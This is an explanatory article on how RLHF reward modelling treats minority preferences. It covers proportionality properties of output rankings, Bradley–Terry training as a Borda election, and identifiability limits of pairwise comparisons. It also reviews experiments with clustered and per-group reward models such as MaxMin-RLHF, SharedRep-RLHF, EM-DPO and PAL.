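Pairwise proportionality is always achievable when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the farther they are from that person's favourite in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of such patterns, gives the example of a politician whose favourite tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if that politician preferred 70% to 40%. Preferences about the amount of religious language in a message of condolence might follow the same pattern.

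For these populations, Halpern and colleagues can satisfy all three properties at once. With k = 5, the first output ranks a response on the left above one on the right if at least one quota of people does, the second does so if at least two quotas do, and so on. Ranking the right-hand response higher takes all five quotas in the first output, four in the second, and only one in the fifth. No output can meet both conditions for the same pair, because that would take six quotas of people and there are only five. The outputs therefore range from favouring the left of the line to favouring the right.

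The other exception is single-crossing preferences, where people can be ordered on a line so that, for any two responses, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. The developer can copy the ranking of every (n/k)th person, rounding up if needed. If t quotas of people share a preference, they occupy an unbroken stretch of the line that includes at least t of the chosen people. The copied rankings therefore satisfy pairwise proportionality and PSC, but not always positional proportionality.

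Real rankings rarely fit either pattern exactly. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built test elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters from sports results, music charts and other rankings. Only 1.3% of these elections were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing, and nearly all of those came from boxing rankings. These rankings are not value judgements, but Boehmer and Schaar also cite an analysis of votes from the 2002 Irish general election. In two sets of more than 10,000 votes, over 95% of voters would have to be removed to make the rest single-peaked. A population outside both patterns may still have a proportional output, but neither theorem guarantees one.

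### Copying real people or inventing new ones

A developer might prefer to copy k real people's rankings, so that each output represents an outlook somebody holds. Halpern and colleagues show that this can make all three properties unattainable.

In their example, four people rank six responses that form three pairs. Everyone puts the first pair at the top and the third pair at the bottom, but they disagree about the order within each pair. If we call one response in each pair "left" and the other "right", the first person prefers left in all three pairs. The second prefers left only in the first pair, the third only in the second, and the fourth only in the third. Any two people agree about exactly one pair, and the other two take the opposite view of it. So if the developer copies any two of the rankings, a preference held by the other half of the population disappears.

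The developer can solve the problem by combining the first person's ranking with an invented one that puts right first in every pair. Together the two rankings have all three properties, although nobody holds the invented one.

Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, calculate how many extra rankings may be needed when the few are copied from existing ones. They select representative tests that each rank language models, but the mathematics also applies to people ranking responses. If every group of g people out of n earns a place, n/g rankings may not be enough for positional proportionality. Their algorithm always succeeds with about (n/g) × log m rankings, where m is the number of responses, and they prove that some populations need nearly that many. For 1,000 people, groups of 200 and 50 responses, that is about 20 rankings instead of five.

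Invented rankings can also break up an outlook. Suppose four people rank two pairs of options, and all of them place the first pair above the second. Two people prefer the left option in both pairs, and the other two prefer the right option in both. One output ranking could place left above right in the first pair and right above left in the second, while the other output did the reverse. These outputs have all three properties, yet neither matches anyone's ranking. If the first pair concerned religion and the second bluntness, each preference would appear in one of the outputs, but no reward model would combine them as any person does. The three properties protect particular features of rankings, whereas a minority value position may consist of several features together.

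### Small groups and incomplete rankings

None of the properties guarantees representation for a preference with less than one quota of support. In the four-position population with k = 5, the quota is 200, so a preference held only by the 60 people at C can disappear from the outputs. If 140 people elsewhere share it, pairwise proportionality requires at least one output to include it. A small group can therefore lose the preferences that distinguish it even when the outputs keep those it shares with others. The guarantee also rounds down above the quota, so a preference held by 39% of people is guaranteed only one output in five.

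The theorems assume complete rankings, but many annotators compare only a few pairs. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, 2,582 prompts each have judgements from at least ten people, which they describe as a first for a preference dataset. With ten randomly chosen annotators and k = 5, the quota is two people, and a preference held by exactly 20% of the population would reach it on only about 62% of prompts.

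Positional proportionality and PSC depend on where each response stands in a person's ranking. Pairwise proportionality depends only on the share of people who prefer one response to another, which can be estimated from ordinary comparison data. It therefore suits the data best, but unlike the other two, it is not always achievable. Pairwise-calibrated reward ensembles avoid this problem by matching those shares on average instead of meeting a minimum for every pair.

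Halpern and colleagues leave open how to extend their guarantees to partial rankings. They also note that a developer would still have to turn the output rankings into reward functions that a model can learn.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

An older result with a similar name concerns a different problem. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers methods that take the distances between people and divide the people into groups. He proposes three axioms:

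- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible division of the people, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if people in the same group move closer together and people in different groups move farther apart, the groups stay the same.

No method satisfies all three. Suppose there are two camps, each made up of two factions. Richness requires that some distances produce the two camps and others produce the four factions. By consistency, the method must return the camps if distances within each camp are small enough and the distance between camps is large enough. If the people within each faction start out close enough together, multiplying all the distances by a large number leaves the factions compact and far apart. Consistency then requires the method to return the four factions,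 but scale-invariance requires it to still return the two camps.

Kleinberg's impossibility theorem does not show that clustering must erase minorities, because its axioms do not cover group size, quotas or how well a centre represents anyone. The richness axiom also requires that the method be able to return any number of groups, but a developer who trains five reward models has already fixed that number. Kleinberg shows that when the number of groups is fixed, single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest members, satisfies the other two axioms.

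One of his later proofs, which is more relevant to minorities, shows that k-means and similar methods violate consistency when each centre has to be one of the people. Suppose a majority of 900 people are each 10 apart, and a minority of 100 are 1 apart from one another and 11 from everyone in the majority. With two centres, the total squared distance is lowest, at 89,999, when each group has one. Now suppose the majority splits into two halves, with the people within each half only 1 apart and all other distances unchanged. The total is now 45,548 if the minority keeps its centre, but 12,998 if each half of the majority has one. The minority loses its centre although none of its members has changed their views and nobody has moved closer to them or farther away.

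## Theory: what comparisons can reveal about a minority

Quotas, cores and ranking rules all assume that the developer knows what people prefer. But a preference dataset usually contains only choices between two responses, often with no record of who made each one. Training one reward model on those choices predictably disadvantages minorities. If each person made only one choice, clustering cannot reliably find the minority, however many people took part.

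### One reward model as an election

Bradley–Terry training on everyone's comparisons amounts to an election under the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the responses it might face. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores in an ideal case, where the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair and the model can give every response any score.

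The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one score leaves the total penalty unchanged. For a response y, this condition works out as

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z),

where both averages run over the responses z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the win rate the model predicts for a response with score r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. (The averages count y against itself as a tie, which affects every response equally.) The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

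Suppose 100 people compare three replies to the grieving user. F invokes faith, T says that time heals, and S is a bland "I'm so sorry to hear that". People always choose the reply they value more. The table shows how much each group values each reply, from 0 to 10, and the resulting scores. The Borda scores leave out each reply's tie with itself.

| Reply | 30 people | 45 people | 25 people | Average value | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
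|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.40 | 30% | 0 |
| S | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.95 | 62.5% | 0.92 |
| T | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.55 | 57.5% | 0.78 |

The bland reply wins despite having the fewest first choices, because nobody ranks it last. The reply that 30 people love comes last, even though it has the highest average value. If all three replies start out equally likely, the trained language model gives F about 18% of the time when β = 1 and 4% when β = 3.

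Whether F should win is debatable, since it's hard to compare one person's 10 with another's. But the developer can't tell from the comparisons whether this question arises, because a choice between F and S is recorded the same way however much the person cares. Halpern and colleagues show that populations with identical comparison frequencies can differ in which response has the higher average value.

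Replacing each set of votes with the majority's answer before training makes things worse for the minority. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. F wins none here, and would still win none if 49 of 100 people preferred it in both contests.

The Borda score also depends on which responses the developer compares. If the language model writes twenty versions of T for every version of F, a response's score mostly reflects how it does against T. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

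### How far one reward model must miss

*MaxMin-RLHF* contains a theorem about what a group loses under a single reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues divide the population into groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward function. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference in score between the best language model for that group and the one trained on the pooled reward. Each model's score is its reward under the group's own reward function, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

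Averaging the choices of two groups gives a rate closer to that of the larger group. For example, if members of the majority choose a secular reply over a religious one 90% of the time, members of the minority do so 10% of the time, and the minority is a tenth of the population, the pooled rate is 82%. This is 72 percentage points from the minority's rate and 8 from the majority's. In general, with two groups, the distance between the pooled rate and a group's own rate is ε(1 − η), where ε is the difference between the two groups' rates and η is the group's share of the population.

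Choice probabilities can change only so fast as the parameters of a reward model change. A gap in probabilities therefore forces a gap in parameters, which the paper puts at no less than ε(1 − η)/(4D), where D is the largest possible length of a response's list of features. The theorem then carries this over to the language model:

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64·b²·L)] · ε(1 − η) / D².

Here b is the weight on the drift penalty (1/β in the notation used so far), λ measures how well the features cover different directions, and L is another constant of the model. Judging by the constants 64 and D², the proof appears to square the parameter bound. If so, ε(1 − η) should be squared too. The guaranteed gap would then be smaller, but it would still grow with the group's difference from the others and shrink as the group's share grows.

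Once a group is small, the bound depends almost entirely on how different its members are and very little on the group's share. If the minority in the example shrinks from 10% of the population to 1%, ε(1 − η) rises only from 0.72 to 0.79.

The theorem also has a restrictive condition when there are more than two groups. It requires ε to be positive, where ε is the group's distance from some reference group minus the largest distance between that reference group and any other group. If three groups are equally far apart, ε is zero and the theorem does not guarantee a gap, even though pooling their data would plainly leave each group worse off.

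Another assumption, often false, is that one Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. In the example with F, S and T, 70% of people prefer S to F, 70% prefer T to F and 55% prefer S to T, but the best-fitting scores predict 71%, 69% and 54%.

"Impossibility" here means that one reward model cannot be ideal for groups that want different things. The theorem can't be used to calculate how large the loss is in practice, because nobody knows the constants for a real language model.

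### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each response can be given any score, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Real reward models must calculate scores from features of the text so that they can score responses nobody has judged. With this restriction, the guarantee no longer holds. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward function can give the lower reward to the response everyone prefers. This can happen with Bradley–Terry training and with a broad family of similar loss functions.

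A small example, adapted from the starting point of their proof, shows how this happens. Four replies differ in detail and warmth:

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Ninety people like both detail and warmth, and score a reply by adding the two. Ten people like warmth but dislike detail, and score a reply as its warmth minus its detail. From best to worst, the ninety rank the four replies W, X, Y, Z and the ten rank them Y, Z, X, W, so all 100 prefer Y to Z.

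If everyone judges every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores a reply at about 1.29 times its detail minus 0.85 times its warmth. It therefore scores Z slightly above Y. It also makes the same mistake on new replies. If two replies are equally detailed but one has a warmth of 1 and the other 0, the model predicts that 70% of people will prefer the cold one, when nobody would.

The error comes from the other comparisons. Ninety people prefer W to X, and a single unit of detail has to account for that, which raises the weight on detail. On its own, a weight of 1.29 would predict that 93% of people prefer X to Z and 98% prefer W to Z, but the true figure is 90% for both. Subtracting points for warmth lowers the predictions to 85% and 95%. The unanimous comparison has only a weak opposite effect, because Y and Z differ in warmth by 0.01.

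Training on majority answers alone doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule of this linear type that uses only majority preferences must reverse a unanimous preference in some population. They also design a rule that never does this because it treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. The linear model is a simplification, since developers often train the features as well as the weights. But Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer reward models.

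### One answer per person

An obvious response to these failures is to separate the groups before training. This is possible only if a population with groups produces different data from one without them. Statisticians call a feature of a population identifiable if any two populations that differ in it would produce different data, given enough people.

Suppose 10% of the choices in a dataset favour a religious reply. Perhaps one person in ten always wants religious replies, or perhaps everyone wants secular ones but misreads the question 10% of the time. With one answer per person, these two populations look identical. They look very different once each person answers two such questions:

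| Answers | Everyone errs 10% of the time | 10% always choose religious replies |
|---|---|---|
| One question: religious | 10% | 10% |
| Two questions: both religious | 1% | 10% |
| Two questions: one of each | 18% | 0% |
| Two questions: both secular | 81% | 90% |

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that comparisons can fail to reveal a divided population, whatever questions are asked. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, the two halves' probabilities of choosing a given response add up to 1 in every comparison, so each response wins 50% of the time. The data are therefore the same whether the population is split over religion,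 split over bluntness, or indifferent.

More annotators cannot help, because the populations' answers would still match even with infinitely many. Clustering software will return groups anyway if the developer asks for them. With k = 2, it could sort people by the one answer each gave, but in an indifferent population those groups would reflect chance.

The same limit applies to methods that skip clustering and match the share of people who prefer each response, as pairwise-calibrated rewards do. If 10% of people choose religious replies and 10% choose blunt ones, we can't tell from those shares whether they are the same people. Matching the shares can therefore separate preferences that the same people hold, as invented rankings can.

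### What a second answer adds

A single answer from each person is enough to reveal the average outlook. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models each person as a direction in a space of text features and assumes that the person always chooses the response that lies further in that direction. If questions are chosen at random, averaging the directions of those answered "yes" gives the population's average direction after a simple rescaling. The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A developer can then choose the response with the highest average value. However, the model gives every person's direction the same length, which limits how far strength of feeling can vary, so it would not capture the 30 people who loved reply F.

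If each person gives only one answer, the data cannot show how widely people's preferences are spread around their average. Each person's preference direction is a point on a sphere, and each comparison cuts the sphere in half through its centre and measures the share of people on one side. If half the population sits at one point and half at the opposite point, every cut puts 50% on each side, wherever the two points are.

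If each person answers two questions, the developer can measure the share of people in each wedge of the sphere, the region on a chosen side of both cuts, and use these shares to locate the two camps. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of outlooks, including any small groups, even when people sometimes answer inconsistently.

The proof uses the distribution's moments, which are averages of products of its coordinates. The first moment is the average direction and the second describes the spread. One answer from each person determines all the odd-numbered moments, because these change sign if everyone's outlook is reversed. The even-numbered moments don't change sign, and recovering them requires two answers from the same person.

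These results rest on strong assumptions. People's values must fit a weighted sum of known text features, and the developer must be able to write a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. In practice, it may be hard to write two responses that differ only in religious content.

The number of people required can also be enormous, because groups sometimes show up only in the higher moments. If people's outlooks lie on a circle, a population spread evenly around it has the same first three moments as one divided into four equal camps at the compass points, and the two first differ in the fourth moment. The proven sample size for the fourth moment grows with (d + 1)^14 when each person makes two comparisons, where d is the number of dimensions, and with d² when each person makes four. In ten dimensions, these terms are about 4 × 10^14 and 100. The proven sample sizes are upper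 limits, so a better method might need fewer people, but they suggest that asking each person a few more questions takes much less effort than recruiting more people.

The choice of questions also affects what comparisons reveal. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that comparisons collected without choosing the questions can be enough to predict a person's future answers, but often don't reveal how much weight the person gives each feature of the options, even if the person never makes a mistake. A developer who chooses the questions can recover these weights efficiently. A dataset with few questions about religion may be enough to predict most choices without showing who holds a religious outlook.

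### Three options, or a measure of strength

Asking people to choose among three replies instead of two can reveal some of what a second question would. For example, three replies might have religious, neutral and secular wording, differing by equal steps. If everyone is indifferent, each reply gets a third of the choices. In a divided population, half the people might score the replies 2, 0 and −2, and the other half −2, 0 and 2. Under the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to three options, the religious and secular replies then get about 44% each and the neutral one gets 12%. Every pairwise comparison would still split 50–50 in both populations.

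Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics, which shows that the whole distribution of weights can be identified even if each person makes only one choice among three or more responses. The theorem requires that very large weights be sufficiently rare, that the responses vary along every feature, and that the responses a person sees not depend on that person's outlook. The last condition could easily fail if people write their own prompts, since religious users may ask more questions about religion.

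*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for a different model. In this model, people's values for a list of items follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each item and a correlation for each pair. Infinitely many sets of averages and correlations fit any given pairwise data, but choices among three items determine both uniquely, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale. The number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

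Correlations between preferences can change which options a developer should offer. In a survey of sushi preferences, a model without correlations recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna for a menu of two. The model trained on three-way choices recommended sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because people disagree sharply about sea urchin and those who like it tend to like tuna less. This model predicted individual choices only slightly better on the sushi data, at 68% correct compared with 66%, and no better on most of the film ratings. Because it uses a normal distribution, which has a single peak, it can represent a correlation between two preferences but not a separate cluster of people who hold both.

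Asking people how strongly they prefer one response can also replace the second comparison. A divided population would report stronger preferences than an indifferent one. Ge and colleagues prove that one answer of this kind per person identifies the whole distribution for almost any cut-off between weak and strong, although they don't say how many people would be needed. Anthropic's developers collected this information with an early eight-point scale but discarded it before training.

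### What the dataset has to contain

A developer can cluster annotators by their choices only if it knows which choices came from the same person. An anonymous code is enough, but Ge and colleagues say developers typically collect preference data without keeping annotator identifiers. Even without such a code, three-way choices and graded answers can reveal that a minority exists if the assumptions hold, but one answer is weak evidence of whether a particular person belongs to it.

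Developers sometimes collect the necessary information and then lose it. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four responses at a time, so each ranking contained several three-way choices. Splitting a ranking into pairs and treating them as unrelated removes the link that would show whether one person's choices fit together.

Each person must also answer several questions about the same issue. Having many people judge each prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives a good estimate of how divided they are on that prompt, but it doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority on other prompts unless the dataset links each person's answers.

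Recovering one person's full set of weights takes far more data than recovering the population's distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the person must answer at least as many different comparisons as the reward function has weights. Their proof also uses the person's probability of choosing each response, which a single answer doesn't reveal. Most annotators can't provide this much data when the reward function has hundreds of text features.

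Deciding whether someone belongs to a known group takes less data. Suppose members of a religious minority choose the religious reply 80% of the time and everyone else does so 20% of the time. Each religious choice multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the minority by four, and each secular choice divides them by four. If the minority is 10% of the population, someone whose only two choices are both religious has a 64% chance of belonging to it. Someone who makes four more religious choices than secular ones has a 97% chance. For a minority of 1%, similar confidence requires six more religious choices than secular ones, which a typical member would reach after about ten relevant questions. If one comparison in ten concerns religion, that means about 100 comparisons per person, four times as many as each training user supplied in the *PerSPL* tests.

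## Experiments: reward models trained separately for each cluster

If a dataset records which choices came from the same annotator, the obvious way to protect a minority is to train a separate reward model for it. Ninety people who prefer secular replies cannot outvote ten who prefer religious ones if the two groups' choices are kept in separate training sets. One reward model cannot be ideal for both groups, as the theorem on alignment gaps shows, but two models can each fit one group well. The developer can then train the language model to serve whichever group is worse off. In some experiments this has raised a minority's results by 10 points or more. But most of these experiments used simulated annotators in groups that the researchers had created, and few of those groups were small.

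### Raising the worst group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, has two stages. The first is the expectation-maximisation procedure described earlier, which sorts the annotators into groups over several rounds and fits a reward model to each group. The second stage trains one language model for everybody, in rounds:

1. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
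2. Each group's reward model scores the answers, and the program averages the scores for each group.
3. The program picks the group with the lowest average.
4. A training step moves the language model towards answers that this group's reward model scores highly, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the majority's reward model gives the secular reply 2.2 and the religious reply 0, and the minority's does the reverse. If the language model initially writes the secular reply 80% of the time, the majority's average reward is 1.76 and the minority's is 0.44, so training shifts the model towards religious replies. Ignoring the drift penalty, the model settles at writing each reply half the time, where both averages are 1.1. The single reward model in the earlier example favoured the secular reply by at least nine to one.

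Chakraborty and colleagues first tested separate reward models on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. A majority that wanted positive reviews supplied 80% of the preference data, and a minority that wanted short ones supplied 20%. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

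Their larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposite wishes. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the training data included 30 from each group. By the fourth round of sorting, every annotator was in the right group. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the wishes of the second group in each pair, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

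| What the second group wanted | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, outnumbered ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only a PhD student in the field could follow | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Very informative answers | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The gains over the last column are 10 to 15 points, but they probably overstate how much the method helps a minority. The last column comes from heavily skewed data, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting annotators only when the two groups were equal in size. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, the gains are 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each percentage being compared has a standard error of about 7 points. Still, the first group in each pair also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF, so all six differences favor it.

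### When the worst-off group is small

A reward model trained separately for one group learns only from that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with minorities that supplied 1% to 20% of the data. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF's reviews scored by the minority's standards. The two groups' scores were close only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Max-min can correctly identify the worst-off group and still serve it badly, because that group's reward model is a poor guide to what the group wants.

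Mukherjee and colleagues explain this with a standard bound for linear reward models, in which the possible error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies. A 1% group has a hundredth of the data, so its bound is about ten times as wide as one based on everyone's comparisons. For a 20% group, it is about 2.2 times as wide. The 20% threshold is specific to this dataset because the error depends on the number of comparisons rather than the group's percentage. In a dataset of a million comparisons, a 1% group would have 10,000, which might be enough.

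Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, splits each reward model into two parts. A shared layer, which learns from everybody's comparisons, turns a response into a small number of features. Each group then has its own weights on those features, so a small group's data only has to determine the weights.

They compared the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems. In the new film test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority put 70% of its weight on positive reviews and 30% on short ones. In the maths test, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, but both put 20% of their weight on correct answers. The scores below measure how well the language model satisfied the minority. A model trained with max-min on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

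| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features recovered roughly two-fifths of the shortfall for a 1% minority in both tests, and more than half for a 5% minority on maths. At 15% and 20%, the minority did better on maths with a separate reward model, probably because it had enough data to train one and the shared features only restricted it.

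The maths results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF served a 1% minority better than a 5% or 10% one, which a shortage of data can't explain. The paper's margins of error are about 0.003, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

Both tests suit the method because the two groups in each share a preference. Mukherjee and colleagues say that SharedRep-RLHF reduces to MaxMin-RLHF if the groups share nothing. Their theory also seems to understate the error for very small groups. The error bound for SharedRep-RLHF depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the group's own share, yet a group with no comparisons would have no data to determine its weights. The model must also still learn any feature that only the minority cares about, such as religious content, mainly from the minority's few comparisons.

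The method assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group. If the developer doesn't, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using MaxMin-RLHF's sorting step, but they didn't test whether this step can find a 1% group.

### Three equal groups and imperfect clusters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report larger gains from clustering. They simulated 60 annotators in three equal groups, which preferred concise answers, detailed answers, and technical or formal answers. Each annotator judged answers to between 15 and 18 of the same 20 prompts, which gave 971 comparisons. Their method, PA-RLHF, describes each annotator by the average embedding of the answers they preferred, plus a number for the answers' length. K-means sorts the annotators into three clusters, and each cluster gets its own simple reward model.

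Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three have 20 annotators. The "majority" is the group that the single reward model fitted best, at 56%, against 41% and 40% for the other two. With separate models, it was the group fitted worst, at 63.5%, against 69% and 73%. The experiment therefore shows that pooling can favour one group over others of the same size, but it does not test how clustering treats a small group.

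The clusters also matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443. The index measures how often two groupings agree on whether to put a pair of people together or apart, and it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The task was easy because the groups differed largely in the length of answer they wanted, and length was one of the measurements used for clustering. Differences in values rarely correspond to something so easy to measure.

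The original accuracy of 46.9% is a weak baseline because it is below the 50% expected from chance. The test set held a quarter of the annotators, or about 80 comparisons per group if spread evenly, which gives each group's accuracy a standard error of around 5 points. The gains of 28 and 33 points for the two worst-served groups are too large to be due to chance, but the narrowing of the gap could easily be. The reward models were tested on new annotators but on the same 20 prompts used in training, so the result may not carry over to new questions.

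### Partial membership

MaxMin-RLHF and PA-RLHF put each annotator in exactly one group. Chidambaram and colleagues, who showed that single two-way choices cannot reveal a divided population, propose EM-DPO, which allows partial membership. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. EM-DPO trains one language model for each type of annotator. To calculate an annotator's degree of membership in a type, it multiplies together the probabilities that the type's model gives to the annotator's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, then multiplies the result by the type's estimated share of the population. It then divides this product by the total over all types.

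The earlier annotator's three choices have a combined probability of 0.504 under the first type's model and 0.048 under the second's. If the two types are equally common, the annotator has a 91% probability of belonging to the first. If the first type makes up only 10% of the population, that probability drops to 54%, and nearly half the weight of this person's choices goes into training the majority's model. The drop is statistically sound, since three choices are weak evidence of membership in a rare group, but it means that a small group needs more comparisons per person for its members to be assigned to it reliably.

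In the main test, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from four countries to simulate 1,500 annotators, each answering 32 questions with probabilities that matched their country's poll results. The table shows how often the best-fitting model for each country chose the answer its annotators preferred.

| Country (share of annotators) | One model for all | K-means, then DPO | EM-DPO | True country known |
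|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico (30%) | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained about 3 points, and two of the other three lost a little. Plain k-means did nearly as well as EM-DPO. On the paper's other measure, which also reflects how strongly a model favours the preferred answer, EM-DPO beat both for every country. The simulation draws each answer independently from the national results, so a simulated Briton may give an unusual answer to one question but has no consistent minority outlook. The test can therefore show whether clustering separates countries, but it contains no minority value positions within them.

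In a second test, each annotator made only one choice, and two of the three planted personalities were exact opposites. When annotators chose between two options, EM-DPO reached 51.5% and 55% for the opposed pair, little better than one model for all annotators. When they chose among three, it reached 58.4% for both, as we would expect from the identifiability theorem. Models trained with the true labels reached 76% and 77%, so adding a third option closed only about a quarter of the gap.

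EM-DPO can also settle on a poor solution if its starting groups are poor, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) criticises it for adding considerable complexity without guarantees.

### Blends and shared policies

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns K prototypes, each representing an outlook, and describes every user as a weighted blend of them instead of sorting people into groups. All users' comparisons help train the prototypes and the measure of similarity between responses. For a new user, the method then only has to estimate K weights, so the number of comparisons it needs grows with K rather than with the many dimensions of a text embedding.

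PAL was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted new users' choices correctly 92% of the time. A rival method that clusters users was correct only 55% of the time, because it treats all new users alike. PAL's accuracy is an advantage for members of a minority who were not among the original annotators, provided that one of the prototypes reflects their outlook.

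If no blend of the prototypes matches a user's preferences, more comparisons from that user won't help. Chen and colleagues note that blends can only fall between prototypes. If the prototypes favour religious language in a condolence message at levels of 2 and 8 out of 10, a user who wants 10 gets at most 8. Combinations of traits are a greater problem. If one prototype is secular and gentle and the other is religious and blunt, no blend is both religious and gentle, because making the blend more religious also makes it blunter.

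*Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* argues that a separate control policy for each robot user would be hard to validate and expensive to scale, while a single policy would ignore real differences between users. Its method, PREC, learns to describe robot movements without using preferences, then pools "good" and "bad" labels from users with similar tastes to train a small set of reward models. In simulated walking tasks, PREC gave users more total benefit than either a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Because total benefit can rise while a small group does worse, this result is weaker evidence that small groups are protected than a worst-group score would be.

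PREC's clustering results may be more useful to chatbot developers. The full paper, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), reports that PREC formed better groups than k-means, even when k-means had access to the true features behind users' preferences. K-means has to estimate each person's outlook from a few labels before sorting them, and errors in those estimates put people in the wrong groups. PREC refines the groups and the reward models together, so it judges each user's few labels against a model trained on many people's labels. PA-RLHF has the same weakness as k-means because it fixes its clusters before it trains any reward model.

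### Groups found in real data

With real annotators and no planted groups, the gains are much smaller. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 people into two clusters by their choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two clusters' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. By comparison, PAL raised accuracy from 59% to 93% for known users on summaries from the same source, but only after the choices were relabelled so that length decided every one. Shashidhar and colleagues' single model was barely better than guessing, so their result is weak evidence against clustering, but it gives no sign of a hidden minority.

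Some datasets may contain little disagreement. On Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of real choices between generated images, PAL needed only one prototype to beat the best earlier model. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because of how such datasets are collected. Annotators often follow a strict rubric, which replaces their own preferences with the developer's, and a few people supply much of the data.

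In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

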